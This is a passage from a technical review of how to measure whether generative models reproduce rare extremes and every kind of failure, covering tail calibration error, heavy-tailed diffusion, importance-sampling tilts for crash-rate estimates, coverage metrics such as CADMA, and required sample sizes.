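These versions can give different results. Suppose every city has the same threshold and exceeds it in one hour out of 1,000, both in reality and in the generated data. Suppose also that real downpours always hit ten cities at once, but the generator treats the cities as independent. At least one city then exceeds the threshold in 1.5% of real hours and 13.9% of generated hours. The coordinate error is zero, but the maximum-event log ratio is +2.2.

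The coordinate version takes absolute values so that too much rain in one city can't cancel too little in another. But this hides the direction of the error, so the October study also reports the maximum-event ratio with its sign.

Even a perfect generator would have some error by chance. To estimate how much, Cherkaoui and colleagues split the reference data into two halves and calculate the TCE between them. If about k values exceed the threshold in each of two samples from the same distribution, the average error is roughly 1.13/√k, or 0.23 for k = 25 and 0.16 for k = 50. The halves are smaller than the full samples, so this comparison slightly overstates the noise in the main results.

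The October study tested the following datasets. The last two columns give the expected number of values above the highest threshold for each coordinate.

| Dataset | Coordinates | Evaluation samples | Rarest level | Exceedances in evaluation data | Exceedances in 25,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic power-law distributions | 150 | 5 million each | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.25 |
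| Hourly rain, eastern and western US | 150 | 65,000 each | 1 in 1,000 | 65 | 25 |
| US wildfire sizes, 1992–2024 | 1 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 |

The rain data come from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an hourly US weather analysis. At the rarest level in the synthetic data, most coordinates have no training example above the threshold, so a model must extrapolate to get the frequency right.

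The noise floor for rain is probably too low as a guide to future weather. Cherkaoui and colleagues split the data at random, and storms often last several hours, so hours from one storm can appear in the training data and in both halves of the evaluation data. This overlap makes the halves more alike than two separate years would be.

### What heavy-tailed noise gains and costs

*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two ways around the Lipschitz theorem: start from heavy-tailed noise, or use a map that isn't Lipschitz. The May study tests the first by comparing two models that use normal noise, DDPM (a standard diffusion model) and a flow model, with denoising Lévy probabilistic models (DLPM), which use α-stable noise. This noise has a power-law tail with index α when α is below 2, and is normal when α = 2.

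The main comparison used 50,000 samples per dataset, a tenth of them for testing, and 20 repetitions of each experiment. The synthetic data had 30 coordinates. The table gives the average coordinate TCE.

| Model | Power-law data, 1 in 100 | Mixture with rare groups, 1 in 100 | Wildfires, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, normal noise | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| DDPM, normal noise | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
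| DLPM, α = 1.7 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| DLPM, α = 1.9 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.27 means the frequencies are wrong by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 1.18 means a factor of about 3.3. With 5,000 test samples and as many generated ones, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.16 at the one-in-100 level, so the flow model's results are not far above the noise. DLPM's error of 1.18 also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.60 compared with 0.04 for the flow model.

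Heavy-tailed noise did have one advantage on the wildfire data. DLPM with α = 1.7 had the lowest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the overall difference between two samples, at 0.083, compared with 0.141 for DDPM and 0.202 for the flow model. But the flow model had the smallest errors at the one-in-20 and one-in-100 levels. Its error at the one-in-ten level was 1.28, compared with 0.34 for DDPM, so a model that is accurate at one threshold may be inaccurate at another.

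Cherkaoui and colleagues explain the results with bounds on two sources of error. The first, mentioned earlier, is stopping the noising process before only noise remains. For heavy-tailed data with normal noise, the bound on this error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the length of the process. With DLPM it shrinks exponentially in T, which is the expected benefit. The second source is learning error. Its bound for DLPM is proportional to T, because T is also the number of denoising steps and the errors of the individual steps can add up. In their example, an error of ε per step grows to 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is 12% for ε = 0.1% and 128 steps.

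These are upper bounds under different assumptions for the two models, so comparing them can't prove that one model is better. They also measure error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. A generator could fail to produce any event rarer than one in 10,000, and its total variation error would rise by only about 0.0001. The theory is therefore a plausible explanation for why DLPM is harder to train, but it gives little information about the far tail.

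In a separate test with up to 1,000 training examples, DDPM had a lower MMD than DLPM in 5, 30 and 50 dimensions. With 10,000 examples, DLPM did better in 5 and 30 dimensions, but DDPM still did better in 50.

As a control, the October study set all the network's parameters to zero but left the noise and sampling procedure unchanged. It did this for DLPM and for t-EDM, a diffusion model whose noise follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. On the synthetic data, the far tail of the trained t-EDM was nearly the same as that of the zeroed version. Its extremes came almost entirely from the noise, so a good TCE wouldn't have meant that it had learned anything about real extremes. DLPM learned some of the synthetic tail, though inaccurately, but on the rain data it too stayed close to its zeroed version. Both models learned meaningful tails for wildfire sizes, where each of the 25,000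 examples has only one coordinate.

*Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if noise has equally heavy tails in every direction, and a map and its inverse are both Lipschitz, the map's output also has equally heavy tails in every direction. This is another drawback of such noise, because real data often have heavier tails in some directions than in others. Rainfall, for example, may have a much heavier tail than temperature.

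Pachebat's alternative avoids heavy-tailed noise by changing the scale of the data. It replaces each heavy-tailed coordinate x with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), trains an ordinary flow model with normal noise, and reverses the transformation after sampling. The reverse step is exponential and therefore not Lipschitz, so the output can have a power-law tail. Pachebat tested the method on synthetic data with up to 100 coordinates and 10,000 training samples. With a tail index of 2, none of the method's runs failed badly, compared with 17% to 33% for a method based on heavy-tailed noise. With a heavier tail (index 1.5), 2% to 14% of the runs of Pachebat's method failed.

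### Stretching the extremes after training

Radial tail repair leaves the generator unchanged and moves its most extreme samples further out. It describes each sample by its direction and its radius, which is its distance from the origin. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the radius and direction become independent far from the origin and the radius follows a power law. The repair uses these two properties in three steps.

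To find where the tail begins, Cherkaoui and colleagues took 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples. In each set, they tested 30 cut-offs that kept from 6% to 30% of the samples, always the most extreme ones, and looked for the radius beyond which radius and direction appeared independent. They used the larger of the two radii, u, as the start of the tail for both sets.

They then fitted a power law to the radii beyond u in each set,

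P(radius > r) ≈ π·(r/u)^(−α),

where π is the share of samples beyond u and α is the tail index. Finally, they moved each extreme generated sample along its own direction to the radius that is equally rare in the real data:

new radius = u·(π_real/π_gen)^(1/α_real)·(r/u)^(α_gen/α_real).

Samples only ever move outwards, and the correction phases in between u and 1.25u.

Suppose that u = 10, that 10% of both real and generated samples lie beyond it, and that the tail index is 1.7 for the real data and 3 for the generator. A generated sample at radius 30 then moves to about 69.5. In the generated data, 0.37% of samples lie beyond 30, and the same share of real samples lie beyond 69.5.

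The researchers applied the repair to DDPM and to DDIM, which uses the same trained network but adds no random noise during denoising. It consistently reduced the coordinate, radial and maximum-event errors on the synthetic and rain datasets. MMD hardly changed for rain but rose for the simpler synthetic distribution. The repair doesn't move samples inside u, so the increase comes from moving the extreme ones, and whether that move was an improvement can't be judged from MMD.

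The synthetic tests give the method some advantage, because their distributions have the power-law tails that the repair assumes and the original model hadn't trained on the 5,000 real samples used to fit it. The rain result is more convincing because its fitting samples came from the training data. Each model also had only one training run, and the May study found that results can vary widely between runs.

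On the wildfire data, the repair overcorrected and produced too many very large fires. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute this to fitting a power law to a tail that only approximately follows one. Random error in the fit also matters. With 300 extreme radii, the standard error of the fitted tail index is about 6%. When the fit is extrapolated from the most extreme 6% of samples to the one-in-100,000 level, an error of that size changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 1.65.

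The repair also can't change the directions of the samples. If a generator never produces heavy rain in two particular cities at once, stretching its samples will only increase the rainfall in the wrong combinations of cities. The repair suits data that remain meaningful when multiplied by a constant. Doubling the rainfall in every city still gives a possible rain map, but doubling every position and speed in a traffic scene may not give a possible scene.

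### How tail errors affect a crash estimate

Suppose heavy rain occurs in 1 in 1,000 real scenes and the car under test crashes in 1% of those. Heavy rain then contributes 10 crashes per million scenes. If all other conditions contribute 5, the true rate is 15 per million. If a generator produces heavy rain only one-fifth as often as it really occurs, rain contributes only 2 crashes per million. The estimate then converges on 7 per million, less than half the true rate, however precise the importance sampling is.

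If the tester has measured the log ratio of −1.61 for heavy rain, they can correct for it by multiplying the weight of every rainy scene by 5. This restores the rate of 15 as long as the rainy scenes are realistic in other respects.

Errors often grow with severity, though, so one factor isn't enough. Suppose that, up to a constant,

p(x) = (data density)·exp(−cS(x)).

Multiplying the generator's density by exp(βS) gives the data density times exp((β − c)S), so tilting the generator by β has the same effect as tilting the real distribution by β − c. At β = c, the tilt only restores the real frequencies, even though the samples look strongly tilted compared with the generator's usual output. At any positive β below c, high scores are still rarer than in reality.

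In the earlier example, the real X is standard normal and failure means X > 4. If c = 0.5, the generator's distribution is normal with mean −0.5, and its failure probability is 3.4 in a million instead of the true 31.7 in a million. A tilt of β = 4 then centres the samples on 3.5 instead of 4, so 31% of them fail instead of 50%. Raising β to 4.5 would centre them on 4 again, but the weights correct only for the tilt, so the estimate would still converge on 3.4 in a million.

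In this case, the tester could correct the estimate by extrapolating from milder events. The log ratio of generated to real exceedances is −1.30 at a threshold of 2 and −1.76 at 3. A straight line through these points gives −2.22 at 4, close to the true value of −2.23. This works because the error has a simple form. But if the real tail follows a power law and the generator's is normal, the log of the density ratio falls roughly in proportion to x² far out, so c keeps growing and no single tilt strength can offset it. With S = x, the tilted generator would still have a finite normalising constant, but the real distribution tilted the same way would not.

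Repair and tilting can also be combined. Let T be the map that stretches extreme samples. If the tester draws x in proportion to p(x)·exp(βS(T(x))), the stretched samples T(x) follow the tilted version of the repaired distribution. Each has the usual weight, Z·exp(−βS(T(x))), where Z is the average of exp(βS(T(x))) under p. A crash estimate with these weights would apply to the repaired distribution, including its repaired tail.

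TCE works with any number computed from a sample, so a tester can apply it directly to the score. For traffic, the tester would compare how often generated and recorded scenes reach each level of closeness to a collision. This is more relevant than testing speeds and distances separately, because a generator can produce the right number of fast cars and short gaps but combine them too rarely.

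## Whether every kind of failure is found

A tilted sampler may find only one of several ways to fail, even if the generator reaches every level of danger as often as real data do. Suppose again that X is standard normal, but failure now means X > 4 or X < −4.2. The upper region has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000 and the lower region has a probability of 1.33 in 100,000, so the failure probability is 4.50 in 100,000.

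The earlier tilt, with S = x and β = 4, draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. That sampler produces a value below −4.2 about once in eight quadrillion draws. With 10,000 samples, the tester gets an estimate close to 3.17 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 0.07 per 100,000. The estimate leaves out 30% of failures and is about 20 standard errors too low.

The estimate is still unbiased in the strict sense, because almost impossible runs with huge estimates balance all the runs that come out too low. A single sample at −4.2, for example, would have an importance weight of exp(8 + 16.8), or 59 billion, and would raise the estimated probability in a run of 10,000 to about six million. Such runs also give the estimator an enormous true variance. Reducing the true error to 10% would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ samples, compared with 2.2 million for plain sampling.

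*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives a series of such failures. In its examples, the tilt that large deviation theory recommends produces an estimator whose variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling, grows as the event gets rarer, or is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

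Effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because its formula contains only the weights of samples the tester has drawn. About 5,000 of the 10,000 samples lie above 4, and their effective sample size is about 1,800, the same as it would be if the lower region didn't exist. Repeating the run with new random numbers would almost certainly give the same wrong answer.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any pair of thresholds γ and −kγ with k between 0 and 3. As γ grows, the true relative error of a sampler centred on γ grows exponentially. But with any practical number of samples, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the measured error stays small. The missed region can even contain most of the failures. With a lower threshold of −3.8, the same sampler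 would miss 70% of them.

### Samplers that reach several regions

An adaptive search can also lose a region that its earlier samples pointed to. Suppose the cross-entropy method adjusts the mean of a single normal sampler, using 1,000 samples per round, full steps (η = 1) and the distance to the nearest threshold as its measure of danger. The first round draws from the base distribution, so its ten most dangerous samples usually include some from each side. Their expected average is about 0.7, because the upper threshold is slightly closer. If the second round is centred on 0.7, there is about a 97% chance that none of the samples it keeps are on the lower side. In that case, the centre moves to about 3.3 and, a round later, to 4.2, where the sampler will almost never draw from the lower region.

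*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions. As the sampler adapts, it can easily miss the third region and assign it too little probability, which biases the estimate.

If the tester knows where both regions are, a mixture of tilts solves the problem. Drawing half of the samples with β = 4 and half with β = −4.2 gives each sample the weight

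w(x) = 1 / (½·exp(4x − 8) + ½·exp(−4.2x − 8.82)).

About 550 samples are then enough for a 10% error, only 100 more than the upper region needs by itself.

The mixture method tested earlier on a traffic-sign classifier needs the most probable point in each failure region. To find these points, Arief and colleagues take the most probable failure, set aside everything on the far side of a plane through it, and repeat the search in what remains until no failures are left. In the example, the search finds the failure at 4, then the one at −4.2, and stops.

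For a complicated simulator, one method searches a failure region learned by a neural network. It sets the threshold so that the network classifies a case as safe only if some simulated safe run was at least as extreme in every input. If making the inputs more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run, the learned region contains every real failure, and the method estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. This condition can easily fail in traffic. A car that crosses a junction slightly late may hit the tested car, while one that crosses much later passes safely behind it.

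A sampler with heavy tails can reach regions that the tester doesn't know about. A Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails) centred on 4 puts 3.9% of its samples below −4.2. It needs about 4,600 samples for a 10% error over both regions, roughly eight times as many as the mixture. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* combines heavy tails with a mixture and chooses the number of components automatically. Heavy tails help much less when there are hundreds of inputs, because a stray sample is unlikely to land in any particular region.

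Tempering, which raises the tilt in small steps, is another remedy. The ladder of tilts from the rocket and racing-car tests starts with scenes from the base distribution, so scenes near several failure regions can remain through the early steps. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) similarly uses a nested sequence of increasingly rare events for systems with several failure modes. However, the sample can lose a region along the way. If a region holds 0.1% of the probability at some step, a sample of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none from it.

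Testers can also repeat the whole search from different starting points. If 5% of random starts lead to a region, 20 searches will all miss it 36% of the time, and 60 will all miss it 5% of the time.

### Learning the distribution of failures

A more flexible approach is to train a generative model on failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to produce disturbances, such as sensor noise, that make a system fail. The model is meant to sample from the base distribution restricted to failures. They argue that searching for the single worst or most likely failure tends to find only one kind, whereas a diffusion model can represent several.

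One of the paper's five test problems has two standard normal inputs and fails when the second is above 3 and the first is either above 3 or below −3. These two failure regions are equally likely and have a total probability of 3.6 in a million. The paper gives 35 in a million, which is about ten times too high. In another problem, a controller balances a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The largest problem adds 1,200 noise values to the readings of an F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

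Delecki and colleagues needed reference failures from plain sampling to judge the variety of the generated ones. For a simulated lunar lander, that took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time, which would have produced about 1,100 failures. They compared the generated failures with the references on three measures. The failure rate is the share of generated cases that fail. Density measures how typical the generated failures are of the real ones, and coverage measures how many real failures have a generated one nearby.

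*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, extends the method to starting positions and speeds that vary. A car approaches a four-way intersection from the south, and a second car, the intruder, comes from one of the four directions. The tested car receives noisy measurements of the intruder's relative position and velocity at 23 moments, so each case contains 92 noise values. The researchers trained a separate model for each direction of approach, as follows:

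1. Draw starting states and noise from the base distribution, run the simulator, and record how close the cars came to each other.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate noise for a given starting state and a given closeness.
3. Ask it for cases at least as dangerous as the worst 10% of the previous batch, and run the simulator on them.
4. Add the results to the data, and train the model again on all cases below the new 10% cut-off.
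5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cut-off reaches zero, which means a collision, or stops falling.

Training took 5 to 30 rounds, or 16 to 90 hours on one older graphics card. At 256 simulator runs per round, training the model for intruders from the south took only about 1,500 runs. The plain simulations that provided the reference failures took three weeks on a computer cluster.

The table compares the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which used a normal distribution.

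| Intruder from | Reference failures | Failure rate, plain sampling | Failure rate, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1,028 in 707 million runs | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0.80 | 0% | none generated |
| North | 1,892 in 2.5 million | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 1,083 in 50 million | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
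| East | 1,017 in 11 million | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

The diffusion model made collisions about 150,000 times more common for intruders from the south, but only six times more common for those from the north. For intruders from the north, the cross-entropy method had nearly three times the diffusion model's failure rate but about half its coverage. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off, because trying to generate less common kinds of failure will also produce more cases that don't fail.

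The west result shows that the failure rate and density aren't enough to tell whether a model finds every kind of failure. The model's density there was 0.87, close to its 0.89 in the east, so its collisions were about equally typical of real ones. But 57% of the reference collisions in the west had no generated collision nearby, compared with 22% in the east.

Neither study weights the samples used for training. If one round produces too few failures of some kind, the next round has too few to train on, and nothing in the procedure corrects the shortage. Wang and colleagues also chose a sensor noise level that would produce enough collisions, so their failure rates don't apply to a real sensor.

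### Five failures on a ruler

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that a single quality score can't distinguish a generator that produces unrealistic samples from one that leaves out part of the data. It proposed two scores instead, precision to measure how realistic the samples are and recall to measure how much of the data they cover. Later versions estimate both from distances between samples.

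For example, five real failures might be marked on a ruler at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 12 cm. The first three are rear-end collisions and the last two are side collisions. Each mark is the centre of an interval that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. With k = 1, the intervals extend 1 cm in each direction around the rear-end collisions and 2 cm around the side collisions.

Generator A produces failures at 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7 and 11. Generator B produces failures at 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7, so it has no side collisions. The definitions in the table follow *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025).

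| Score | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated points inside at least one real point's interval | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | Share of real points inside at least one generated point's interval | 1 | 0.6 |
| Density | Average number of real intervals around a generated point, divided by k | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | Share of real intervals that contain at least one generated point | 1 | 0.6 |

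Precision and density are the same for both generators, but recall and coverage are lower for the one that produces no side collisions. Density can exceed 1 because intervals overlap. Salvy and colleagues found a density of 2.47 for one image generator, which they traced to unusual real images with very large neighbourhoods.

Recall has a similar weakness because it draws intervals around generated points. A's lone point at 11 is 9.3 cm from its nearest generated neighbour, so its interval runs from 1.7 to 20.3. Side collisions almost anywhere on the ruler would therefore count as covered. Coverage avoids this by drawing intervals only around real points.

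But coverage gives A a perfect score too, although only one in five of its failures is a side collision, compared with two in five in reality. The same thing happens with large samples. Suppose a generator produces some kind of failure at r times its real frequency, and that the real and generated sets are the same size. Going outwards from a real failure of that kind, each new point is real with probability 1/(1 + r). The neighbourhood contains no generated point only if the first k points are all real, so the expected coverage is

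1 − 1/(1 + r)^k.

With k = 5, this is 0.97 for the correct frequency, 0.87 for half of it and 0.38 for a tenth. A perfect generator therefore averages less than 1, and its average drops to 0.875 at k = 3. Wang and colleagues do not state k or the distance they used, so their 0.78 for the east is hard to interpret.

### Trucks that only the real data contain

Clipped Coverage, an alternative from Salvy and colleagues, counts the generated points in each real point's neighbourhood, rather than only checking whether there are any. It divides each count by k, caps the result at 1 so that an overcrowded region cannot make up for an empty one, and averages over all real points.

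This average is about 0.75 for a perfect generator with k = 5, because some neighbourhoods receive fewer than five points by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the expected average for every possible number of good samples and use these values to convert the raw score. After conversion, if a share x of the generated samples is bad, the set scores 1 − x. A score of 0.4 means the set covers the data as well as one in which 40% of the samples are good.

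The researchers tested whether Clipped Coverage detects a group missing from the generated set, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The real set and the "generated" set each contained 20,000 photographs from eight of the classes. They then added photographs of trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while the corresponding density score stayed the same because every generated image still looked like a real one.

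The paper reports that the score responded even to the smallest group of trucks, which was probably about 25 trucks, or 0.125% of the real set. The paper gives this share as 0.00125%, but that would be a quarter of one photograph, and the maximum of 2,500 trucks it mentions suggests that its percentages are 100 times too small.

Leaving out 0.125% of the data lowers a well-calibrated score by about 0.00125. In another test, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs per set, Clipped Coverage had a standard deviation of up to 0.008 across repeated measurements with different photographs. A drop caused by 25 missing trucks is detectable when nothing else changes, but it would be too small to detect when comparing two separately trained generators.

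### Matching failures one to one

*CADMA* (2026) corrects the overcounting by pairing real and generated samples. A pair is allowed only if the generated sample lies in the real one's neighbourhood, and each sample can belong to only one pair. An algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs, and three scores follow:

- Capacity-aware coverage is the number of pairs divided by the number of real samples.
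- The mode-dropping score is ordinary coverage minus capacity-aware coverage.
- The mode-collapse score is the number of generated samples in any real neighbourhood minus the number of pairs, divided by the number of real samples.

On the ruler, generator A's single side collision can pair with only one of the two real ones. All three real rear-end collisions are paired, so there are four pairs and coverage is 0.8. The other two scores are both 0.2, because one real side collision and one generated rear-end collision are left unpaired. Coverage also equals the overlap between the two sets of frequencies, because at least 60% of the failures in each set are rear-end collisions and at least 20% are side collisions.

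One test used a mixture of seven normal distributions. The researchers gradually moved generated samples from six of them into the seventh, so the correct score fell from 1 to one seventh. Ordinary coverage stayed much too high because a few remaining samples were enough to cover many real ones. The researchers ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, moving samples from nine classes into one, and two more tests in which unrelated samples replaced good ones. Over the four tests, the average error was 0.209 for ordinary coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for CADMA, though Clipped Coverage was slightly better than CADMA in one test.

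The mode-dropping score is easy to misread because it excludes groups that are missing altogether. It counts only real samples that have a generated sample nearby but no partner. The score is zero for generator B, even though B produces no side collisions. In the test with seven groups, it rose as six of them thinned out and then fell when they vanished. Only the lower capacity-aware coverage shows that something is missing.

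The list of uncovered samples may be more useful to a tester than any of the scores. When the researchers applied CADMA to 25,000 images from the generator StyleGAN-XL, the uncovered real images included old-style aircraft and roosters. The generator produced some ostrich-like birds, but too few, and it produced too many red cars. A similar list of uncovered collisions would give engineers specific cases to examine.

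### Small groups and the choice of features

All of these scores weight each kind of failure by its share of the reference failures. If one in 1,000 reference collisions involves a child running into the road, a generator that never produces such collisions has its score lowered by at most 0.001, however serious the omission.

A very small group can also appear covered when the generator produces none of its members. If the group has k members or fewer, their neighbourhoods must extend into other groups. On the ruler with k = 3, the interval around the side collision at 10 runs from 1 to 19, and the interval around the one at 12 runs from 1 to 23. Both now contain rear-end collisions from generator B, so B's coverage rises from 0.6 to 1 although it still produces no side collisions. Clipped Coverage uses the same neighbourhoods, so it can have the same problem.

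CADMA limits the problem by capping each radius at the average for all real samples, but it normally uses k = 70. Smaller values gave scores that were too low even when both sets had the same distribution. Its CIFAR-10 tests had 2,500 photographs per class, so 70 neighbours were a small part of one class. In a reference set of 1,000 collisions, 70 neighbours would be 7% of the whole set and could include several kinds of collision.

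The result also depends on which features are used to measure the distance between two samples. Suppose two kinds of collision at the intersection differ by three standard deviations in one of the 92 noise values, and the other 91 are unrelated to the difference. Two collisions of different kinds are then typically only about 2% farther apart than two of the same kind, so most neighbourhoods would contain both kinds, and a generator that produced only one could still score well. If the tester instead described each collision only as front, side or rear, the two kinds might become indistinguishable or separate perfectly.

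Salvy and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested seven coverage scores, including Clipped Coverage, on a set of sanity checks designed by other researchers. All seven failed a check in which the real and generated data never overlapped in one dimension but had identical distributions in many others.

For photographs, both Clipped Coverage and CADMA take their features from DINOv2, a large network trained on images. Salvy and colleagues call the choice of network an open question. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, warns that a network trained on everyday photographs may not extract meaningful features from weather maps, and describes a rainfall study that trained its own feature network on rainfall data instead. For collisions, the features should reflect differences that matter to the engineers, such as which car failed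 to brake or which measurement was wrong.

### A coverage rate that ignores variety

Some papers use "coverage rate" in a very different sense. Gu and colleagues define it as the percentage of generated scenarios that meet a chosen condition for being extreme. In their example, wind above 25 metres per second is extreme because it exceeds the 99th percentile. If 8 of 100 generated samples exceed it, the coverage rate is 8%, which they take as a sign that the model produces too few extremes. But only 1% of real wind speeds exceed the 99th percentile, so the model produces eight times as many extremes as it should, unless the user wants only extremes.

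This coverage rate is the same kind of quantity as Wang and colleagues' failure rate, and a strong tilt can bring it close to 100% even if it produces only one kind of failure. In the example with two failure regions, a tilt of β = 8 gives a coverage rate of 99.997%, but practically all the failures are above 4 and none are below −4.2.

Gu and colleagues recommend reading the coverage rate together with the average width of the generated scenarios' range. The width would expose a generator that repeats nearly the same case, but it could miss one that produces only one kind of failure, because scenarios of the same kind can also vary widely. The tilted normal distribution, for example, has the same variance at β = 8 as at β = 0. Calculating the coverage rate separately for each kind of failure would reveal kinds the generator misses, but only if the tester already knows about them.

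## How much a finite dataset can support

Tilting requires examples of the rare outcomes it makes more frequent, and testing tail coverage requires real extremes to compare with the generated ones. A dataset of 10,000 scenes contains about ten examples of a one-in-1,000 event and probably none of a one-in-a-million event. Several theorems show how strong a tilt such a dataset supports and which measures of a generator's quality can be estimated reliably from it.

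### Tilting the data before training

Mandal and colleagues' reweight-and-retrain method applies the tilt to the data instead of to a trained model. They sample n points with replacement from a dataset of n, with probability proportional to exp(βS(x)), and train an ordinary diffusion model on the new set. (The paper writes θ for β and allows several scores at once.) The finished model needs no guidance, so it avoids the errors guidance introduces. But each new score or tilt strength requires another training run, and resampling can only copy points already in the dataset.

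For one-dimensional data within a fixed range, Mandal and colleagues prove that no other estimate of the tilted distribution has a smaller worst-case error as n grows, where error is the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative probabilities. The theorem keeps β fixed while n grows without limit, so it doesn't cover a strong tilt of a small dataset. It also assumes very little about the data. A tester who knew the data were normally distributed could estimate the mean and variance from 10,000 points and then tilt the fitted distribution to any strength.

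Another theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With d coordinates (at least three) and light enough tails, the expected distance between the reweighted data and the true tilted distribution is at most

C·m·C_w·(n^(−1/d) + W·n^(−1/2)).

Here C is a constant, m measures how spread out the data are under a tilt of strength 2β, C_w = Z(2β)·Z(−2β), and W = √Z(2β)/Z(β).

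The term n^(−1/d) reflects the usual curse of dimensionality and would remain without a tilt. With 5 million points in 50 dimensions it is 0.73, not much less than its value of 1 for a single point. The tilt acts mainly through C_w. For standard normal data with S = x, Z(β) is exp(β²/2), so C_w is exp(4β²), which is 55 at β = 1 and 8.9 million at β = 2.

Much of this growth comes from the method of proof. One step bounds the average of 1/(mean weight)² by Z(−2β), which is exp(2β²) for normal data. In a large enough sample, the mean weight is close to Z(β), so this average is actually close to 1/Z(β)², or exp(−β²). With that value, C_w would be exp(β²), which is only about 55 at β = 2.

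Mandal and colleagues give another bound for bounded scores, and its constant also grows exponentially with β. They expect better proofs could reduce the growth to a polynomial. A final theorem extends the analysis of reweighting error to the trained diffusion model. It assumes that the network fits the reweighted data well, that the network's error varies smoothly, and that the other sources of diffusion error are small.

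### How many points remain

In a large sample, the effective sample size is the actual size times Z(β)²/Z(2β). For standard normal data, this factor is exp(β²)/exp(2β²) = exp(−β²). With 10,000 points, the effective sample size is about 3,700 at β = 1, 183 at β = 2 and one at β = 3.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a less pessimistic rule. They prove that weighted estimates become accurate at a sample size of roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that produced the samples. The required size can differ from this by a factor that depends on how much the log weight varies. For the normal tilt, the log weight is βx − β²/2. Under the tilted distribution, x has mean β and standard deviation 1, so the log weight has standard deviation β and mean β²/2, which is the KL divergence.

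The table compares the two measures. The fourth column allows for two standard deviations of the log weight. The last column uses 3.85, the average value of the largest of 10,000 points.

| β | Effective points out of 10,000 | exp(KL) | exp(KL + 2β) | Share of the tilted distribution beyond the largest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 1.6 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 183 | 7.4 | 400 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 90 | 36,000 | 20% |
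| 4 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 8.9 million | 56% |

At β = 3, a sample of 10,000 is borderline by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, since it is far above 90 but below 36,000. This is consistent with the last column, which shows that the data extend over about 80% of the tilted distribution.

The two measures differ because the effective sample size depends on squared weights. At β = 3, the average squared weight comes mostly from points near x = 6, and only about one draw in a billion exceeds 6. A dataset without such a point usually gives a better estimate than the formula implies, but the rare dataset that contains one gives an enormous error. The effective sample size calculated from the 10,000 points would typically be about 40, because the dataset has no points near 6 to reduce it to the theoretical value of one.

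Chatterjee and Diaconis show the same gap for binomial distributions. If a tester reweights 100 tosses of a fair coin to imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, exp(KL) is about 3,700, while the variance-based criterion requires 2.8 million samples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the effective sample size to the chi-square divergence, which determines how many samples guarantee a small mean squared error for every bounded quantity. Sanz-Alonso's *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both the KL and the chi-square divergence.

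*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for convergence. As the problem gets harder and n grows with it, the relative error vanishes if and only if the weight of a point drawn from the target, divided by n, tends to zero in probability. The KL divergence is only the average of the log weight, so it can give a slightly different answer.

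The earlier problem with failure at X > 4 shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the sampler is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the failures, 4.23 and 0.047. The KL divergence of the failures from this sampler is 0.38, so a few samples are enough for a rough estimate. Yet the weights have infinite variance, so the effective fraction is zero. Beh and colleagues prove that this kind of sampler remains consistent for ever rarer events, however slowly n grows. They also conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once n is large enough for it to work.

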